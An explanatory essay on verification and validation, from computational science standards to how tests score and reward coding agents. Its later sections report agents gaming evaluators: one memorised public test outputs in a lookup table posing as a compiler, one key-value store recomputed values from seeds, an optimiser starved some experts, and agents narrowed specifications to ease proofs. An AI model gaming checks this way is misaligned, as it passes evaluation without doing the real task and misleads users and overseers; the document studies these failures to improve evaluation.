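# Verification and validation in the training and evaluation of coding agents

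## Verification, validation and coding agents: the basic ideas

Verification and validation are two checks that engineers and scientists make on computer programs, especially those that simulate physical systems. Verification checks that the code does what its specification or equations require. Validation checks that the specification or equations fit the real system and the purpose they serve. A program can pass verification and still be useless, which matters for coding agents (AI systems that write and run software) because their developers mostly train and score them with tests.

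The simplest equations for an object falling from rest leave out air resistance, so gravity adds 9.81 m/s to its speed every second. For a fall of 100 metres, the exact solution, v² = 2gh, gives a landing speed of 44.3 m/s. A program can approximate this speed in small steps. At each step it moves the object by the current speed times the step length, then raises the speed by 9.81 times the step length, and it stops once the object reaches the ground. Steps of 0.5 seconds give about 49 m/s, steps of 0.1 seconds give 45.1, steps of 0.01 seconds give 44.4, and steps of 0.001 seconds give 44.3. The results approach the exact answer as the steps get shorter, which is good evidence that the code solves its equations.

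A real object dropped from the same height meets air resistance. If its terminal speed V, the speed at which air resistance balances its weight, is 30 m/s, it can't land at 44.3 m/s, because a fall from rest never takes it past 30. If drag grows with the square of the speed, the landing speed is v = V√(1 − e^(−2gh/V²)), or about 28.3 m/s. The program overstates the speed by more than half and gives about two and a half times the actual impact energy. The code has no bug. It correctly solves equations that are wrong for this object because they leave out air resistance, so a shorter step would only bring the result closer to 44.3.

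### Where the distinction comes from

The usual wording of the distinction between verification and validation comes from software engineering. Barry Boehm discussed the subject in *Guidelines for verifying and validating software requirements and design specifications* (1979), and in a 1984 article he had developers ask themselves "Am I building the product right?" (verification) and "Am I building the right product?" (validation).

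Specialists in fluid dynamics adapted the distinction. Roache (1998), in *Verification of Codes and Calculations*, credited Boehm's 1981 textbook and a 1990 paper by Frederick Blottner on hypersonic flow for the formula that verification is "solving the equations right" and validation "solving the right equations". Roache considered the two as distinct as mathematics and physics. Only validation requires experiments, because it tests whether the equations describe a particular flow. Someone who applies a code for incompressible flow to a vehicle re-entering the atmosphere at Mach 20 has a modelling problem, even if the code solves its equations correctly. Roache also argued that people can validate only a calculation or a range of calculations made with a code, not the code itself. The drag-free program above, for example, would work well for a steel ball rolling off a table.

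*Verification and Validation in Computational Fluid Dynamics* (Oberkampf and Trucano, 2002) traces the underlying debate, which is older than the slogans, to operations research, where people were building models of factories, economies and wars. The Society for Computer Simulation published the first definitions, in which verification compares a program with a conceptual model (the equations and assumptions) and validation compares it with reality. The American Institute of Aeronautics and Astronautics kept this distinction in its *Guide for the Verification and Validation of Computational Fluid Dynamics Simulations* (1998). Under the guide's definitions, verification does not establish anything about the real world, and validation measures accuracy "from the perspective of the intended uses of the model". Oberkampf and Trucano argue that verification should come first because several errors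 can cancel and make a faulty simulation agree with an experiment by luck.

Software standards defined the terms differently. In the early definitions from the IEEE, the engineers' professional body, verification meant checking that each phase of development meets the requirements set in the previous phase, and validation meant testing the program for compliance with specified requirements. Validation in this sense can rely on the written requirements alone, so a program that faithfully implements a mistaken requirement passes. Collofello (1988), in *Introduction to Software Verification and Validation*, used much the same definitions but warned students that the terminology was "often confusing and conflicting". Collofello also repeated the testing theorist William Howden's argument that nobody can claim a product is correct without showing that its formal specification reflects exactly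 what users expect.

Later standards state this explicitly. IEEE Standard 1012 (IEEE, 2004) distinguishes whether software conforms to its requirements from whether it "satisfies its intended use and user needs". NASA's software handbook likewise treats validation as a check of the requirements themselves against customer and user needs, in both normal and abnormal operation.

Software engineers usually validate against what users need, and computational scientists validate against measurements. This is because a payroll program has no physical experiment to be compared with, while a simulation of a falling object predicts a speed that doesn't depend on what users want. Oberkampf and Trucano expected long-lasting confusion wherever the two professions work together. A coding agent that writes a simulation for a client needs both kinds of validation, because the results have to match measurements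 and be the ones the client wanted.

### What a coding agent does

A coding agent is built around a language model, a system that has learned from very large amounts of text and code to continue a given text. Because the model by itself only produces text, developers connect it to a computer through an ordinary program, often called a harness. The model writes a command, such as one to open a file, change some lines or run a program. The harness runs the command and adds the result to the text that the model reads next. This repeats until the agent signals that the task is finished or reaches a limit.

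Those limits can be generous. Vetto's *ProgramBench Vetted* describes a benchmark Meta released in May 2026, in which an agent must rebuild a program it can run but whose code it cannot read. The agent gets up to a thousand steps and six hours. Four leading agents spent between 23% and 34% of their actions trying things out on the original program.

Suppose a user asks an agent for the landing speed of an object dropped from 100 metres. The agent writes and runs a program, gets an error message about a missing variable, fixes the line and runs it again. It gets 49 m/s, shortens the time step, sees the result settle at 44.3 m/s and stops. The agent made each fix in response to the computer's output, but no error message will report that the model omits air resistance. *A Tool-Invariant Framework for Teaching and Assessing Computational Methods* (Engelhardt, 2026) makes this point to physics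 teachers whose students now direct agents. It recommends running the drag-free case first, because that case has an exact answer, and then adding drag. But the scientist still has to choose the physical model: "The agent will implement a wrong model beautifully."

### Tests and oracles

Even before language models, people could not check every machine-written program by reading it. Roache recalls that a symbolic-algebra system in the 1980s produced some 1,800 lines of dense Fortran that no one could have checked by eye. The code was instead checked by running it on problems with known solutions. Software developers use a simpler form of the same idea every day.

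A test is a short piece of code that runs part of a program on a chosen input and compares the output with an expected one. *SWT-Bench* (2024) defines a test as failing if running it throws an error and passing otherwise. A test suite is a collection of tests. A machine can determine the outcome from the exit code alone, a number that a program returns when it ends, with zero for success. *SWE-Factory* (2025), a system for producing training and benchmark tasks in bulk, reads results this way. The paper reports that the exit code can be misleading, because in some tasks the "failure" before a repair meant that the test suite had crashed while loading and no test had run.

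Testers cannot try every possible input, so they choose some. For each one, they need an oracle, which determines whether the observed output is correct. An oracle may be a formula, an older program, a measurement or a person.

A test for the falling object might run the program with a height of 100 metres and require a result within 0.1 of 44.3 m/s. The oracle is the formula v² = 2gh, so passing is evidence that the code solves the drag-free equations, which is verification. If somebody drops the actual object, measures 28.3 m/s and uses that as the expected value instead, passing is evidence that the equations fit the object, which is validation. Only the origin of the expected number distinguishes the two here, and the exit code doesn't show it.

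### How a benchmark scores a patch

Coding benchmarks are built from such tests. *SWE-bench* (2023), the most influential, contains 2,294 problems from 12 popular Python projects on GitHub. Each problem starts from an issue, which is a bug report or feature request, that the project's developers later resolved through a pull request, a proposed set of changes to the code. The agent receives the text of the issue and the code as it stood before the change, but not the tests. It must produce a patch, which is a list of edits.

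The scoring program then applies the patch and runs the project's tests. *SWE-bench Goes Live!* (2025) describes the two groups of tests that count. The FAIL_TO_PASS tests failed on the old code and should pass once the issue is fixed; most of them came with the original pull request. The PASS_TO_PASS tests passed before and should still pass, so they catch damage to other features. A patch must pass every test in both groups. *Characterizing the Failure Modes of LLMs in Resolving Real-World GitHub Issues* (2026) points out that a partial repair therefore counts as a failure. If a task has 203 tests, a patch that passes 202 of them scores zero. In 2023 the best language model, Claude 2, solved 1.96% of the problems.

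A pass therefore verifies a patch against a specification that consists of whatever the selected tests require. Those tests may require too little. *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (2025) points out that the benchmark runs the test files that the original pull request modified, which may not cover everything a new patch affects. The tests may also require too much. In one task they import a function named `get_annotation`, which the issue does not mention, so many sound repairs fail before their behaviour is tested.

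That example comes from OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026). SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 problems that OpenAI selected in 2024 with the help of software engineers. "Verified" refers to their review of the tasks, not to any extra check on patches that pass. OpenAI later audited 138 problems that its o3 model did not solve consistently and found serious faults in the tests or description of 59.4% of them. That percentage does not apply to the whole set, because the audit covered only problems that were hard for o3, but it still means that about 82 of the 500 tasks, or one in six, were faulty. OpenAI also found that leading models could reproduce some of the original fixes from memory. It stopped reporting the score and recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead.

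That recommendation did not last either. Pass rates on SWE-Bench Pro rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, and OpenAI estimated in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* that about 30% of the tasks were broken and withdrew its advice. Ganhotra (2026), in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, wants every leaderboard to publish an audit trail that includes the hidden requirements its tests assume. According to *Building to the Test* (2026), hidden test suites are still almost the only way anyone evaluates coding agents.

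### How a pass becomes a reward

Developers also use tests to train agents through reinforcement learning. The language model attempts a task, a grader gives the attempt a numerical score (the reward), and an algorithm adjusts the model to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. In the simplest version, the reward is 1 if all tests pass and 0 if any test fails.

Suppose an agent attempts one task eight times and passes twice. If the reward is 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure, the average is 0.25. A common method subtracts this average from each attempt's reward, which leaves +0.75 for each pass and −0.25 for each failure. It then makes the choices in the passing attempts more probable and those in the failing attempts less probable. If all eight attempts pass or all eight fail, the differences are zero and the agent learns nothing from the task. This is one reason to base the reward on the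 fraction of tests passed. Vetto describes tasks with many behavioural checks as valuable because they provide a denser reward, though its headline score counts a task as resolved only when every test passes.

The reward reflects only what the tests check. The earlier test requires 44.3 m/s, so an attempt that includes air resistance and produces 28.3 m/s gets no reward. That is fair if the instructions said to ignore air resistance. But if they only asked how fast this object will land, training makes the better answer less likely.

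### "Verifiers" and "validation sets"

Machine-learning researchers call almost any grader of this kind a "verifier". *The Verification Horizon* (2026) applies the word to executable tests, rubrics (written criteria against which a person or an AI system marks the work) and reward models (AI systems that learn to predict how people would rate an output). The paper treats them all as stand-ins for human intent, but the term covers both verification and validation. A test whose expected values come from the specification serves verification, while a reward model trained on users' ratings serves validation because it estimates, if only roughly, what users want.

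Other papers use the terms no more consistently. *Humans are Missing from AI Coding Agent Research* (2026) uses "verification" to mean a user's ability to judge whether an agent's output meets the task requirements. *Discovery Agents for Real-Time Analytics* (2026) describes a "Verification Agent" that checks syntax, dependencies and data formats and then issues a "ValidationReport". The sample report has the status "VALIDATED" beside a runtime check marked "false", but nothing in it is validation by Roache's definitions.

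The term "validation set" can mislead in a different way. In machine learning, it means data that developers keep out of training and use to compare versions of a system or choose its settings. This data usually comes from the same source as the training data. Suppose someone trains a system on 9,000 simulated drag-free falls and keeps another 1,000 as the validation set. The system may predict those 1,000 landing speeds almost perfectly and still be wrong about every real object with appreciable drag, because the validation set also leaves out drag.

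A score of 80% or a reward of 1 means little unless we know where the expected answers came from. We also need to know whether it measures how well the code meets its specification or how well the specification fits the world and the people who will use the software.

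## How computational science checks code and models separately

Computational scientists check a simulation in three steps. In code verification, they look for mistakes in the program by running it on problems with known answers. In solution verification, they estimate the numerical error in the calculation they need, whose exact answer is unknown. In validation, they compare the result of that calculation with an experiment.

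### Code verification

Most simulations divide time or space into small steps, so even a correct program gives answers with some error. The telling sign is how fast the error shrinks as the steps get smaller. If e1 is the error with coarse steps and e2 is the error with steps r times smaller, the observed order of accuracy is

p = ln(e1/e2) / ln(r)

Suppose halving the step cuts the error from 0.004 to 0.001. The observed order is then p = ln 4 / ln 2 = 2, so each halving divides the error by four. Every numerical method also has a formal order, which mathematicians derive on paper. *Method of Manufactured Solutions (MMS)*, part of a software manual from the US energy laboratory NETL, describes comparing the two orders as a rigorous way to verify code. If the observed order is lower than the formal order, either the steps are still too long or the program has an error.

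The program for the falling object uses Euler's method, whose formal order is 1. Without air resistance, the object should fall 78.48 metres in 4 seconds. The program gives 76.52 metres with steps of 0.1 seconds and 77.50 metres with steps of 0.05 seconds. Halving the step halves the error, from 1.96 to 0.98 metres, so the observed order is also 1.

If the programmer typed 9.18 instead of 9.81, the errors become 6.88 and 5.96 metres, and the observed order drops to 0.2. Shorter steps push the order closer to zero because they don't reduce the error caused by the typo. The method also catches mistakes that an ordinary test would miss. With 9.80 in place of 9.81, the landing speed from 100 metres settles at 44.27 m/s, well within a tolerance of 0.1 m/s, but the error in the 4-second distance stops shrinking at 0.08 metres.

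*Model Validation and Uncertainty Quantification, Volume 3* points out, however, that with extremely small steps, the computer's rounding errors can exceed the error that testers want to measure.

These checks require an exact answer, but people mostly write simulations for problems that don't have one. The method of manufactured solutions gets around this by starting from the answer. The tester picks a formula, puts it into the equation, and adds the difference between the two sides to the equation as an extra term, which makes the formula an exact solution of the altered equation.

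For an object falling with air resistance, the equation is dv/dt = g − gv²/V², where V is the terminal speed. A tester can pick v = t² as the solution. The left side is then 2t, while the right side, with V = 30 m/s, is 9.81 − 0.0109t⁴. Adding 2t − 9.81 + 0.0109t⁴ to the right side makes v = t² an exact solution. With this term added, the program should give a speed close to 9 m/s after 3 seconds, and the error should shrink at the method's formal order as the time step gets smaller. The error won't shrink at that order if the programmer gave the drag term the wrong sign.

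*Code Verification by the Method of Manufactured Solutions* points out that the chosen solution doesn't have to be realistic, so it doesn't matter that no real object falls like this. According to the paper, the method has "a theorem-like quality" when testers also refine the steps systematically. But the result covers only the parts of the program that the chosen formula exercises. The developers of PyLith, a program that simulates earthquakes, use the method to check their code's order of accuracy, adding the leftover term as a force (described in PyLith's *Method of Manufactured Solutions*). Engineers can test an agent's finite element code the same way.

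Engelhardt explains why simulation code written by an agent needs more checking than a standard mathematical library. Nobody reads the library's source before using it, but millions of users would have run into any systematic error by now. A simulation that an agent writes for one person hasn't been tested by other users, and when it is wrong, it still runs and produces smooth plots.

### Solution verification

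Code verification measures error against a known answer. The calculation an engineer needs has no known answer, so the engineer has to estimate its error from the calculation itself, usually by repeating it with finer steps or a finer grid.

With steps of 0.2, 0.1 and 0.05 seconds, the drag-free program gives distances of 74.56, 76.52 and 77.50 metres. The first refinement adds 1.96 metres and the second adds 0.98. If each further halving adds half as much as the last one, the remaining additions (0.49 + 0.25 + 0.12 + ...) total 0.98 metres. The estimate is therefore 78.48 metres, which matches the exact answer even though the procedure didn't use the exact formula. In general, the remaining error is about the last change divided by r^p − 1. Numerical analysts call this method Richardson extrapolation.

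Real problems are less regular, so analysts multiply the estimated error by a safety factor to get the grid convergence index. With a common factor of 1.25, the uncertainty in the finest result here is about 1.2 metres. The Workshop on CFD Uncertainty Analysis (2008), a Lisbon meeting where participants tested their flow codes on a shared problem, required such an uncertainty, not just an error estimate.

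Oberkampf and Trucano list steps that are too coarse in space or time, incomplete iteration, and rounding as sources of error in a solution. They wrote in 2002 that verification testing in fluid dynamics was "severely inadequate" because most people in the field thought a code needed little of it before use.

### Comparing a prediction with an experiment

Engineers often plot the simulation and the measurements on one graph and declare the model valid if the curves look close. Oberkampf and Trucano consider this barely better than a verbal judgement, because such graphs usually leave out the uncertainty in both the simulation and the measurements. V&V 20, a standard from the American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME), replaces the visual comparison with a calculation. Coleman, in *An Overview of ASME V&V 20*, traces the approach to a US Navy programme of the late 1990s, when the Navy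 needed to know whether research codes were good enough to help design ships.

Let S be the simulated value and D the measured value. The comparison error is

E = S − D

This difference contains the model's error, but also numerical error, error from uncertain inputs and error in the measurement. If these last three are independent, their uncertainties combine into a validation uncertainty:

u_val² = u_num² + u_input² + u_D²

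The model error then lies in the interval E ± u_val, with a degree of confidence that depends on how the analyst expressed the uncertainties.

Suppose S = 105 and D = 100, with a numerical uncertainty of 1, an input uncertainty of 2 and a data uncertainty of 2. Then E = 5 and u_val = √(1 + 4 + 4) = 3, so the model error lies between 2 and 8. The Lisbon workshop used uncertainties at the 95% confidence level. If the uncertainties in this example are also at that level, the interval excludes zero and the comparison has detected a model error. But the standard itself uses standard uncertainties, each of which estimates one standard deviation. If the example's values are standard uncertainties, the analyst must multiply u_val by about 2 for 95% confidence, assuming normally distributed errors. The interval then becomes −1 to 11, which includes zero, so the same numbers no longer establish that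 the model is wrong. Anyone who reports a validation uncertainty must therefore also give its confidence level.

If E is much larger than u_val, nearly all of E is model error. The drag-free program overstates the landing speed by 16 m/s, so with a validation uncertainty of 0.5 m/s there would be little doubt that model error was the cause. If E is smaller than u_val, the comparison can't separate the model's error from the noise, and *Validation methodologies for turbulent variable density flows* (2023) calls the accuracy "ambiguous". This result is easy to mistake for success. If the data uncertainty in the example were 6 instead of 2, u_val would be 6.4 and the difference of 5 would fall within it. The model would be no better, but the poorer measurement would make its error harder to detect.

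Eça, Dowding and Roache (2020) stress in *On the Interpretation and Scope of the V&V 20 Standard* that V&V 20 estimates a model's error at one set of conditions and does not pass or fail the model. Deciding whether the model is good enough also requires an error tolerance, which the National Academies' *Assessing the Reliability of Complex Models* (2012) derives from the intended use. If the model's error is between 2 and 8 at 95% confidence, the model is good enough for a user who can tolerate an error of 10 but not for one who can tolerate only 1. A user with a tolerance of 4 needs better data to decide.

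ASME's *Standard for Verification and Validation in Computational Fluid Dynamics and Heat Transfer* (2009) uses a finned-tube heat exchanger as its worked example. It makes the comparison twice, the second time with a model that also accounts for how well heat crosses the joint between fin and tube. The standard is still in use as VVUQ 20, and ASME (2026) lists a companion, VVUQ 20.1, for comparing several quantities at once.

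### Errors that cancel and data used twice

Verification comes before validation because errors can cancel. Suppose a programmer calculates the landing speed of the falling object from the drag-free formula but forgets the factor of 2, writing v² = gh. For a fall of 100 metres, the program gives 31.3 m/s. This is within about 10% of the measured 28.3 m/s, but only because two large errors offset each other: leaving out drag makes the speed too high, and leaving out the factor of 2 lowers it. Fixing the bug would raise the answer to 44.3 m/s, much further from the measurement, so a programmer who could compare the program only with the experiment might well put the bug back. Comparing the program with the exact drag-free solution would have exposed the bug before anyone looked at the measurement.

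Calibration, which means deliberately adjusting a model's inputs until its output fits some data, can also make a wrong model look right. If someone lowers gravity in the drag-free program from 9.81 to 4.0 m/s², the program gives 28.3 m/s for the fall from 100 metres, which matches the experiment. That match is no evidence for the model, because the adjustment guaranteed it. For a fall from 20 metres, the calibrated program gives 12.6 m/s, but the real object lands at about 17.8 m/s.

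Calibration is often unavoidable, and Oberkampf and Trucano accept it where the numerical errors are small. They find it only "weakly defensible" when it compensates for a grid that is too coarse. Roy and Oberkampf (2012), in *Validation*, distinguish calibration from validation because calibration produces a modified model that somebody must still assess against new data. They recommend blind comparisons, in which the experimenters share the conditions of the experiment but withhold the results. Benchmark designers hide tests from coding agents for much the same reason.

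Held-out data stops being an independent test once people adjust the model to fit it. Oreskes, Shrader-Frechette and Belitz (1994), in *Verification, validation, and confirmation of numerical models in the earth sciences*, describe hydrologists who split their data in two, tuned a model on the first part and checked it on the second. The model usually did badly on the second part, so they tuned it again, which made the second part calibration data too. Similarly, if an agent keeps revising a simulation until it matches a set of measurements, those measurements can no longer independently test the simulation.

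### From components to the full system

Testing the complete system in its real operating conditions would be the most relevant experiment, but it is usually the least informative because nobody can measure all the inputs needed to simulate it. The AIAA guide therefore recommends a hierarchy of experiments, which Oberkampf and Trucano describe in four tiers.

| Tier | What engineers test | Physical effects | Quality of the data |
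|---|---|---|---|
| Unit problem | Simple, precisely made special hardware | One complex effect at a time | All important inputs measured, with a full uncertainty analysis |
| Benchmark case | Special hardware with the main features of a subsystem | Usually two or three, interacting | Most inputs measured |
| Subsystem case | Real components | Usually three or more, interacting | Some inputs measured, mainly the most important |
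| Complete system | The real product | All of them | Few measurements, and usually no uncertainty analysis |

For a jet engine, a unit problem might be turbulent flow past a simple shape, and a subsystem case might be the real combustion chamber on a test stand. If the model fails on the unit problem, engineers know which piece of physics to examine, but they may never find out why it fails if it does so only on the complete engine. Tests of complete systems also tend to have fixed schedules and tight budgets, and they are usually meant to check the product rather than the model.

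Tests on the lower tiers don't cover interactions between physical processes. A model can predict turbulence and combustion accurately when each occurs alone and still be wrong when they affect each other, so the upper tiers are necessary even though their data are worse. Some upper-tier tests are impractical, such as destroying a full-scale nuclear containment building to check a simulation. In such cases, confidence in the simulation has to come from the lower tiers and from an understanding of the physics.

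### The limits of a validated result

An experiment tests a model under particular conditions. Engineers call the range of tested conditions the validation domain, and it rarely covers every condition the model's users care about. ASME's *Introduction to VVUQ* (2025) gives the example of a traffic model for busy roads, which planners should validate with rush-hour data, not data from a quiet Sunday morning.

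Roy and Oberkampf use a rocket nozzle to show how uncertainty due to the model can grow outside the tested range. In their hypothetical experiments at five pressures from 1 to 3 megapascals, the mismatch between simulated and measured thrust ranges from 23.0 to 28.8 newtons. The nozzle will operate at 6 megapascals, where a straight line fitted to the five points gives an expected mismatch of 35.6 newtons. The scatter of the points adds 9.7 newtons, which brings the uncertainty due to the model to 45.3 newtons, more than one and a half times the largest mismatch in the tested range.

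This is an honest way to extrapolate, but it assumes that the trend continues. Oberkampf and Trucano warn that even a simple flow can start to behave differently as conditions change, for example by going from steady to unsteady, and no line through the earlier points would predict that. They knew of no general method for deciding how near a new case is to the tested ones.

The purpose matters as much as the conditions. An engineer who wants a landing pad strong enough for any outcome can use the drag-free speed of 44.3 m/s, because air resistance can only slow the object. The same figure is useless for estimating damage to the object. Rykiel (1996), in *Testing ecological models*, treats the context as part of the validation, so a new context requires a new validation, though the earlier result still holds for the earlier context. ASME's standard for medical devices also ties the credibility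 a model needs to the consequences of a wrong decision.

### The objection that validation is impossible

Some earth scientists wanted to stop using the word "validation". *Ground-water models cannot be validated* (1992) called validation "a futile objective", citing cases such as the Dakota Aquifer in South Dakota, where calibration did not lead to a unique model. In 1994, Oreskes and colleagues argued more generally that nobody can verify or validate a numerical model of a natural system.

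They take verification to mean a demonstration of truth. That is possible in a closed system such as a mathematical proof, where nothing from outside can change the result. A groundwater model is open because it requires data on how easily water passes through the rock everywhere in the region, and scientists have measured this only in a few places and usually at a much smaller scale. The measurements also depend on assumptions.

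Agreement with observations can confirm a model to some degree, but it can't prove the model true. Inferring that a model is true because its predictions came true is a logical fallacy called affirming the consequent. If someone promises to stay at home when it rains, finding them at home doesn't show that it is raining. Different models can produce the same output, errors can cancel unnoticed, and a model that fits the past may fail once conditions change.

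Oreskes and colleagues had a practical concern as well as a logical one, because governments were relying on such models to judge the safety of nuclear waste sites, including the proposed one at Yucca Mountain in Nevada. The US Department of Energy defined validation as determining that a model "indeed reflects the behavior of the real world". One group of scientists described its first step as developing a strategy for demonstrating compliance with regulations, which assumes that the result will be compliance. Oreskes and colleagues preferred to describe models with words such as "good", "fair" and "poor", which leave room for further questions.

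Rykiel replied that validation never needed to mean truth. A validated model is acceptable for its intended use because it meets stated performance requirements, and it may meet them even if its account of the mechanism is wrong. Oberkampf and Trucano (2000), in *Validation Methodology in Computational Fluid Dynamics*, likewise found the slogan about solving the right equations somewhat misleading, since it implies that models are either correct or incorrect. They quoted the statistician George Box's remark that "all models are wrong, but some are useful."

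The reply still holds if the logical point is granted, because finding that a model's error lies between 2 and 8 doesn't require the model to be true. But it works only if people state the purpose and the required accuracy beforehand, and Rykiel thought that failing to do so was the most common problem with ecological and environmental models. The objection also still largely applies to a waste site that has to stay safe for thousands of years, because nobody can measure a model's adequacy for that purpose.

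Oreskes and colleagues allowed that an algorithm inside a program may be verifiable, because it can form a closed system. They also expected their conclusion about open systems to hold for many models in economics and artificial intelligence. Ordinary software includes both closed and open systems. A programmer can prove that a sorting routine always puts a list in order. A payroll system, however, depends on tax rules, staff records and other companies' software, all of which change, so evidence that it works applies only to the conditions in which somebody tried it.

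## Where a passing test and working software come apart

A passing test is evidence only about the written requirements and the tested conditions. *Reality Is the Final Verifier* (Krentsel, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) builds a framework for coding agents on these two limits.

### The loop and its gaps

A coding agent starts with requirements R, which state what the program should do, and an environment model M, which states the conditions the program has to cope with, such as the machines, the workload and the likely failures. (M is not a language model, and often nobody writes it down because the tests already assume it.) The agent writes a program P. An evaluator E, which may be a test suite, a code review or a proof checker, accepts or rejects it. The agent keeps revising P until

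E(P, R, M) = pass

R, M and E stay the same throughout. The formula leaves out the intent I, meaning what the people responsible for the software want from it, and the real world W, where the software will run. R is only an attempt to write down I, and M is only an attempt to describe W.

Suppose a client wants to know whether a parcel will survive a fall, and an agent writes the falling-object program from the earlier sections. The program can pass its tests and still fail the client in three ways.

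| Gap | Definition | Example | What addresses it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluation gap | E accepts P although P breaks R under conditions that M includes | The only test uses a height of 100 metres, so a program that always prints 44.3 passes | Verification |
| Model gap | M differs from W | M has no air, but the parcel falls through air | Validation against measurements |
| Requirement gap | R differs from I | R asks for a landing speed, but the client needs to know whether the contents will break | Validation against what people want |

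The two outer gaps match the two kinds of validation that software engineers and computational scientists have long practised separately.

A false acceptance occurs when E passes a program that would violate I under some condition in W. It does no harm if that condition never arises. Software can also fail without a false acceptance. In an example from Krentsel and colleagues, a program runs correctly on a graphics processor until a driver update leaves it too little memory.

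Whether a failure is an evaluation gap or a model gap depends on what M includes, so the label means little unless somebody has written M down. *SpecBench* (2026), a benchmark for long coding tasks, describes an agent that had to write a compiler. The agent ran the public test programs through an existing compiler and stored the outputs in a 2,900-line table. Its "compiler" passed 97% of the public tests and none of the hidden ones. This is an evaluation gap if M covers any program a user might compile, but a model gap if M is just the list of public tests.

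### The key-value store that didn't store values

A key-value store is a simple database in which a client saves a value under a key and later uses the key to get it back. *The Time is Here for Just-in-Time Systems* (Liu, Krentsel and colleagues, 2026) describes a system of agents that wrote such stores from scratch, each tuned to one workload. The basic correctness rule was that a read must return whatever the client last wrote under that key. On one standard benchmark workload, the speed suddenly rose about sixfold after about twelve iterations without progress.

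The agent's key-value store surprised a human reviewer, who inspected the code and found a random-number generator in the part that handles reads. The benchmark produced each value from the key and a small seed by a fixed formula. The agent's store kept only 16 bytes per key and recomputed the value whenever a client asked for it. Every read returned the right bytes, so the store passed every correctness check.

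The trick of storing seeds instead of values saves a lot of memory. In the paper's main workload, 250 million values of 100 bytes take up 25 GB, but their 16-byte seeds take up only 4 GB. With a memory limit of 8 GB, the seeds fit in memory, while a store that keeps the actual values has to fetch many of them from disk, which is much slower.

Krentsel and colleagues find both outer gaps here. They admit they never thought to write in R that the store must keep whatever values clients supply. M contained only values that a program could recompute, but real clients store addresses and photographs, which a program can't recompute. There was no evaluation gap, because the program did what R required under every condition in M.

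Suppose the developers fix only the requirement, by adding that the store must preserve arbitrary values. The store still passes, because the benchmark still sends predictable values and the store returns them correctly. A test that restarts the store might not catch the problem either, because the store could save its seeds to disk.

If they fix only the workload, by using unpredictable values, this program fails, but the agent still optimises against incomplete requirements. Liu and colleagues found, for example, that when a specification mentioned a single value size, the resulting stores assumed that size and silently truncated or padded values of any other size.

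The two repairs were not equally important in this case, though, because the original rule about reads was enough to reject the program once the values became unpredictable. Liu and colleagues list the trick under overfitting to the workload, not under unstated requirements. In another of Krentsel and colleagues' examples, the only flaw was a missing requirement. An optimiser had to balance the load among the "experts" in a language model, which are parts of the network that each handle some of the input. It improved its score by sending some experts no traffic at all. More realistic traffic would not have helped, because the objective did not require every expert to do some work.

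Whether a shortcut is a cheat can also depend on the environment the code runs in. An agent made a key-value store 17% faster on recorded traffic from Meta by using each key directly as a position in a table. This worked only because the keys in the test were whole numbers with few gaps. Most real keys would collide, and the store would return wrong data. If a customer's keys do have this form, Liu and colleagues recommend writing that into the workload description, which makes the shortcut a legitimate specialisation.

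A third defect in their collection is closer to an evaluation gap. In 3 of 675 million reads, one store returned a value while another process was still overwriting it, so the client got a mixture of old and new bytes, which the requirements prohibited. Ten audits of the code missed the defect. The full test run caught it, but a much smaller run would probably have passed the store.

### Specifications depend on assumptions about the world

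Pamela Zave and Michael Jackson set out the logic behind the outer gaps in *Four Dark Corners of Requirements Engineering* (1997), long before coding agents. Zave summarises the paper by calling the environment "the only thing" that matters for requirements. The University of Waterloo's *Terminology* lists their main definitions. A requirement describes the environment as people would like the machine to make it. A domain assumption describes the environment as it is whether or not anyone builds the machine. A specification is something programmers can implement directly.

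If D stands for the domain assumptions, S for the specification and R for the requirement, their condition is

D, S ⊢ R

which means that R must follow logically from D and S together. (Mylopoulos (2019) uses E for the environment, where this formula has D.) S alone is not enough because most requirements concern things that the machine can't sense.

*What are requirements?* (Easterbrook, 2004) explains this with Jackson's example of reverse thrust, which slows an aircraft after landing but is dangerous in the air.

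- R: reverse thrust is enabled only when the aircraft is moving on the runway.
- S: reverse thrust is enabled if and only if the wheel sensors are sending pulses.
- D1: the sensors send pulses if and only if the wheels are turning.
- D2: the wheels are turning if and only if the aircraft is moving on the runway.

If D1 and D2 hold, the specification guarantees the requirement, but D2 does not always hold. In Warsaw in 1993, a Lufthansa aircraft touched down very lightly on a wet runway and reverse thrust would not engage. It ran off the end of the runway and two people died. Several factors contributed to the accident, but in the terms of this example, the software could meet S perfectly and still fail when the pilots needed it.

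Easterbrook draws four checks from this scheme. Verification means checking whether the program satisfies the specification, and whether the specification and the domain assumptions together satisfy the requirement. Validation means checking whether the engineers found all the relevant requirements and all the relevant facts about the domain. The two validation checks correspond to the requirement gap and the model gap.

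### What a formal proof establishes

A formal proof covers every input that meets its assumptions, while a test suite covers only a sample. Zhai, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *From Verification Failures to Reusable Guidance for Coding Agents*, study agents that write a program together with a specification and a proof. The proof has to establish that

for all s and t: if φ(s) holds and P runs from s to t, then ψ(s, t) holds

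Here s is the program's starting state, t is its final state, φ is a condition on the input and ψ is a condition on the result. Zhai and colleagues divide the work into three jobs. Formalization means choosing φ, ψ and the rules that define the programming language. Verification means proving the statement. Validation means judging whether the chosen definitions match the language's real behaviour and the property the user asked for.

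An agent can make a program easier to verify by writing a specification that doesn't capture what the user wants. Suppose a user wants the sum of the whole numbers from 1 to N, and the agent writes a program that always returns 0. If the precondition φ is "N = 0" and the postcondition ψ is "the result is N(N + 1)/2", the proof succeeds because the formula equals 0 when N = 0. But the program is wrong for N = 4, where it should return 10.

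Agents sometimes write specifications that exclude inputs the task requires. Zhai and colleagues asked agents to specify programs in a language where familiar symbols had swapped meanings, so that a minus sign meant addition. The specifications excluded required inputs in 31 of 124 attempts without special guidance and in 26 of 124 with guidance from experts. A proof about the remaining inputs can still be valid, so a separate check on the inputs was needed to reject these attempts.

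The rules that a proof uses to describe the programming language can also be wrong. An early version of the researchers' rules for Python gave 1 as the remainder of 7 divided by −3, where Python gives −2. A proof that relies on such a rule doesn't establish how the program behaves in Python.

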